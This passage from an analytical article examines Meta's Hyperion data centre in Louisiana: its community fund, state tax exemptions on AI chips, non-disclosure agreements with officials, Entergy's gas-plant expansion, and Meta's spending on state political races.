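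Less is known about how the fund will work. The Next Web noted that Meta announced it without saying how many communities would share the $1 billion, over how many years, or who would decide. According to *What does El Paso Get from Meta?* (Tricarico, 2026), Meta opened applications in El Paso, Texas, on 14 September and gave local groups five weeks to propose projects in education, sustainability, economic vitality or community improvement. The city was still waiting for Meta to confirm that local people would have priority for the data centre's 300 or so permanent jobs. A binding contract on hiring could be worth more to El Paso than a grant, because the city could enforce it.

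### Tax breaks

Louisiana exempts Hyperion from state and local sales tax on its equipment, including its AI chips, for 20 years. The exemption on the chips is worth roughly $3.3 billion, according to a calculation by the news site Sherwood News cited in Angelo (2026), *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*. Sherwood News multiplied about $35 billion of chips by a combined tax rate of 9.56%.

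The true figure could be much higher. Meta has since expanded the project from $10 billion to more than $50 billion, and every extra $10 billion of exempt equipment adds about $1 billion to the tax break. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so Meta will probably replace them several times before the exemption ends.

Even the $3.3 billion is more than three times Meta's fund for the whole country. Meta expects Hyperion to provide more than 1,000 permanent jobs, so the exemption would come to as much as $3.3 million a job. That figure leaves out thousands of temporary construction jobs and the $1.6 billion in contracts that Meta says have gone to Louisiana businesses. A separate property tax exemption does have conditions. To get the full benefit, Meta must employ the equivalent of 300 full-time workers by 2030 and 500 by the end of 2034, according to AI News' *Louisiana Hands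 Meta a Tax Break and Power* (2025).

Whether Louisiana made a bad deal depends on what Meta would have done without the tax break. If Meta would have built in another state, Louisiana gave up tax it was never going to receive. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025) reports that several nearby states already offered similar exemptions and Louisiana didn't. The governor, Jeff Landry, told officials to put a deal together and said he would find a way to get the tax break through. But Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, said the industry is growing fast and needs no public support.

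States that compete for a data centre are also bidding in an auction. Suppose the project would be worth $100 million to one state and $90 million to another. The first state can win by offering a tax break of just over $90 million, which leaves it with a gain of less than $10 million. If the two states had agreed to offer nothing, whichever one got the data centre would have kept the full value. By Zuckerberg's own reasoning, the imbalance here is between one large company and many governments that bid against one another.

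### Secrecy

Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for those governments to compare offers. Landry himself signed one in April 2024 with Laidley LLC, Meta's subsidiary for the project. Even the agreement's existence was confidential, according to WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026). Neither side could talk to reporters about the relationship without the other's written consent. If the law required the state to release information, the state had to try to limit what it released and ask a court to block the rest.

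Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, confirmed in Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) that Meta required everyone in the Hyperion negotiations to sign its own confidentiality agreement. She defended the practice, arguing that a company may not want its competitors to know where it plans to build, and that secrecy lets the state bring more officials into the talks early without risking a leak. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project replied that officials can't negotiate well if they can't find out what a company offered elsewhere, and that by the time the public hears about a project, there is usually nothing left to negotiate.

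Some secrecy is reasonable while a company is buying land, because sellers would raise their prices if they knew who the buyer was. That reason disappears once the company announces the project. By October 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had said they no longer require government officials to sign these agreements. Huamani (2026) reports in *'It's impossible to build without them'* that Meta said it was "reviewing" its use of them. Meta could make its compacts much more credible by following its rivals and publishing the terms of its existing deals.

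### Electricity

Zuckerberg writes that Meta keeps electricity prices low by building its own power generation wherever it invests. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building the first power plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre. State regulators approved Entergy's $3.2 billion plan 4–1 in August 2025, according to Floodlight's *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center*. The plan includes three gas plants and 100 miles of transmission lines. Meta has since committed to ten gas plants for the site. Floodlight reports that Hyperion is expected to use more than six times as much energy each day as New Orleans.

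Entergy's other customers are safe from higher bills only if Meta pays the full cost of this expansion. Gas plants can run for 30 years or more, so the contract also has to cover what happens if Meta later needs less power or leaves. Entergy agreed to extra protections for households before the vote. But AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* reports that non-disclosure agreements conceal how much Meta will pay. Regulators could read the contract but couldn't tell the public what was in it, so customers have no way to check whether Zuckerberg is keeping his promise about prices.

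Secrecy also affected what the regulators knew. Floodlight found that state senator Jay Morris had lobbied one regulator to approve the plants. Four weeks after the vote, Morris and his partners agreed to sell Entergy nearly 300 acres for one of the plants. He had also voted for the data centre tax breaks. Morris denies any wrongdoing and says the tax breaks applied to every data centre, not only Meta's. He says he couldn't have told the regulator about the land because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

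### State politics

Meta also spends money to influence who writes state laws on AI. In 2025 it set up political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates who favour the industry. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year. That would pay for 130 competitive state legislative campaigns if each cost $500,000.

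Such spending is legal, and other AI companies and their critics also fund candidates. But states have passed the strongest American laws on AI safety, and they decide on tax breaks for data centres and regulate the utilities that supply them. Zuckerberg says people check the power of businesses, and in a democracy they do that partly by electing legislators. Meta is spending money to influence who those legislators are, while residents near its data centres often can't find out what their officials have agreed to.
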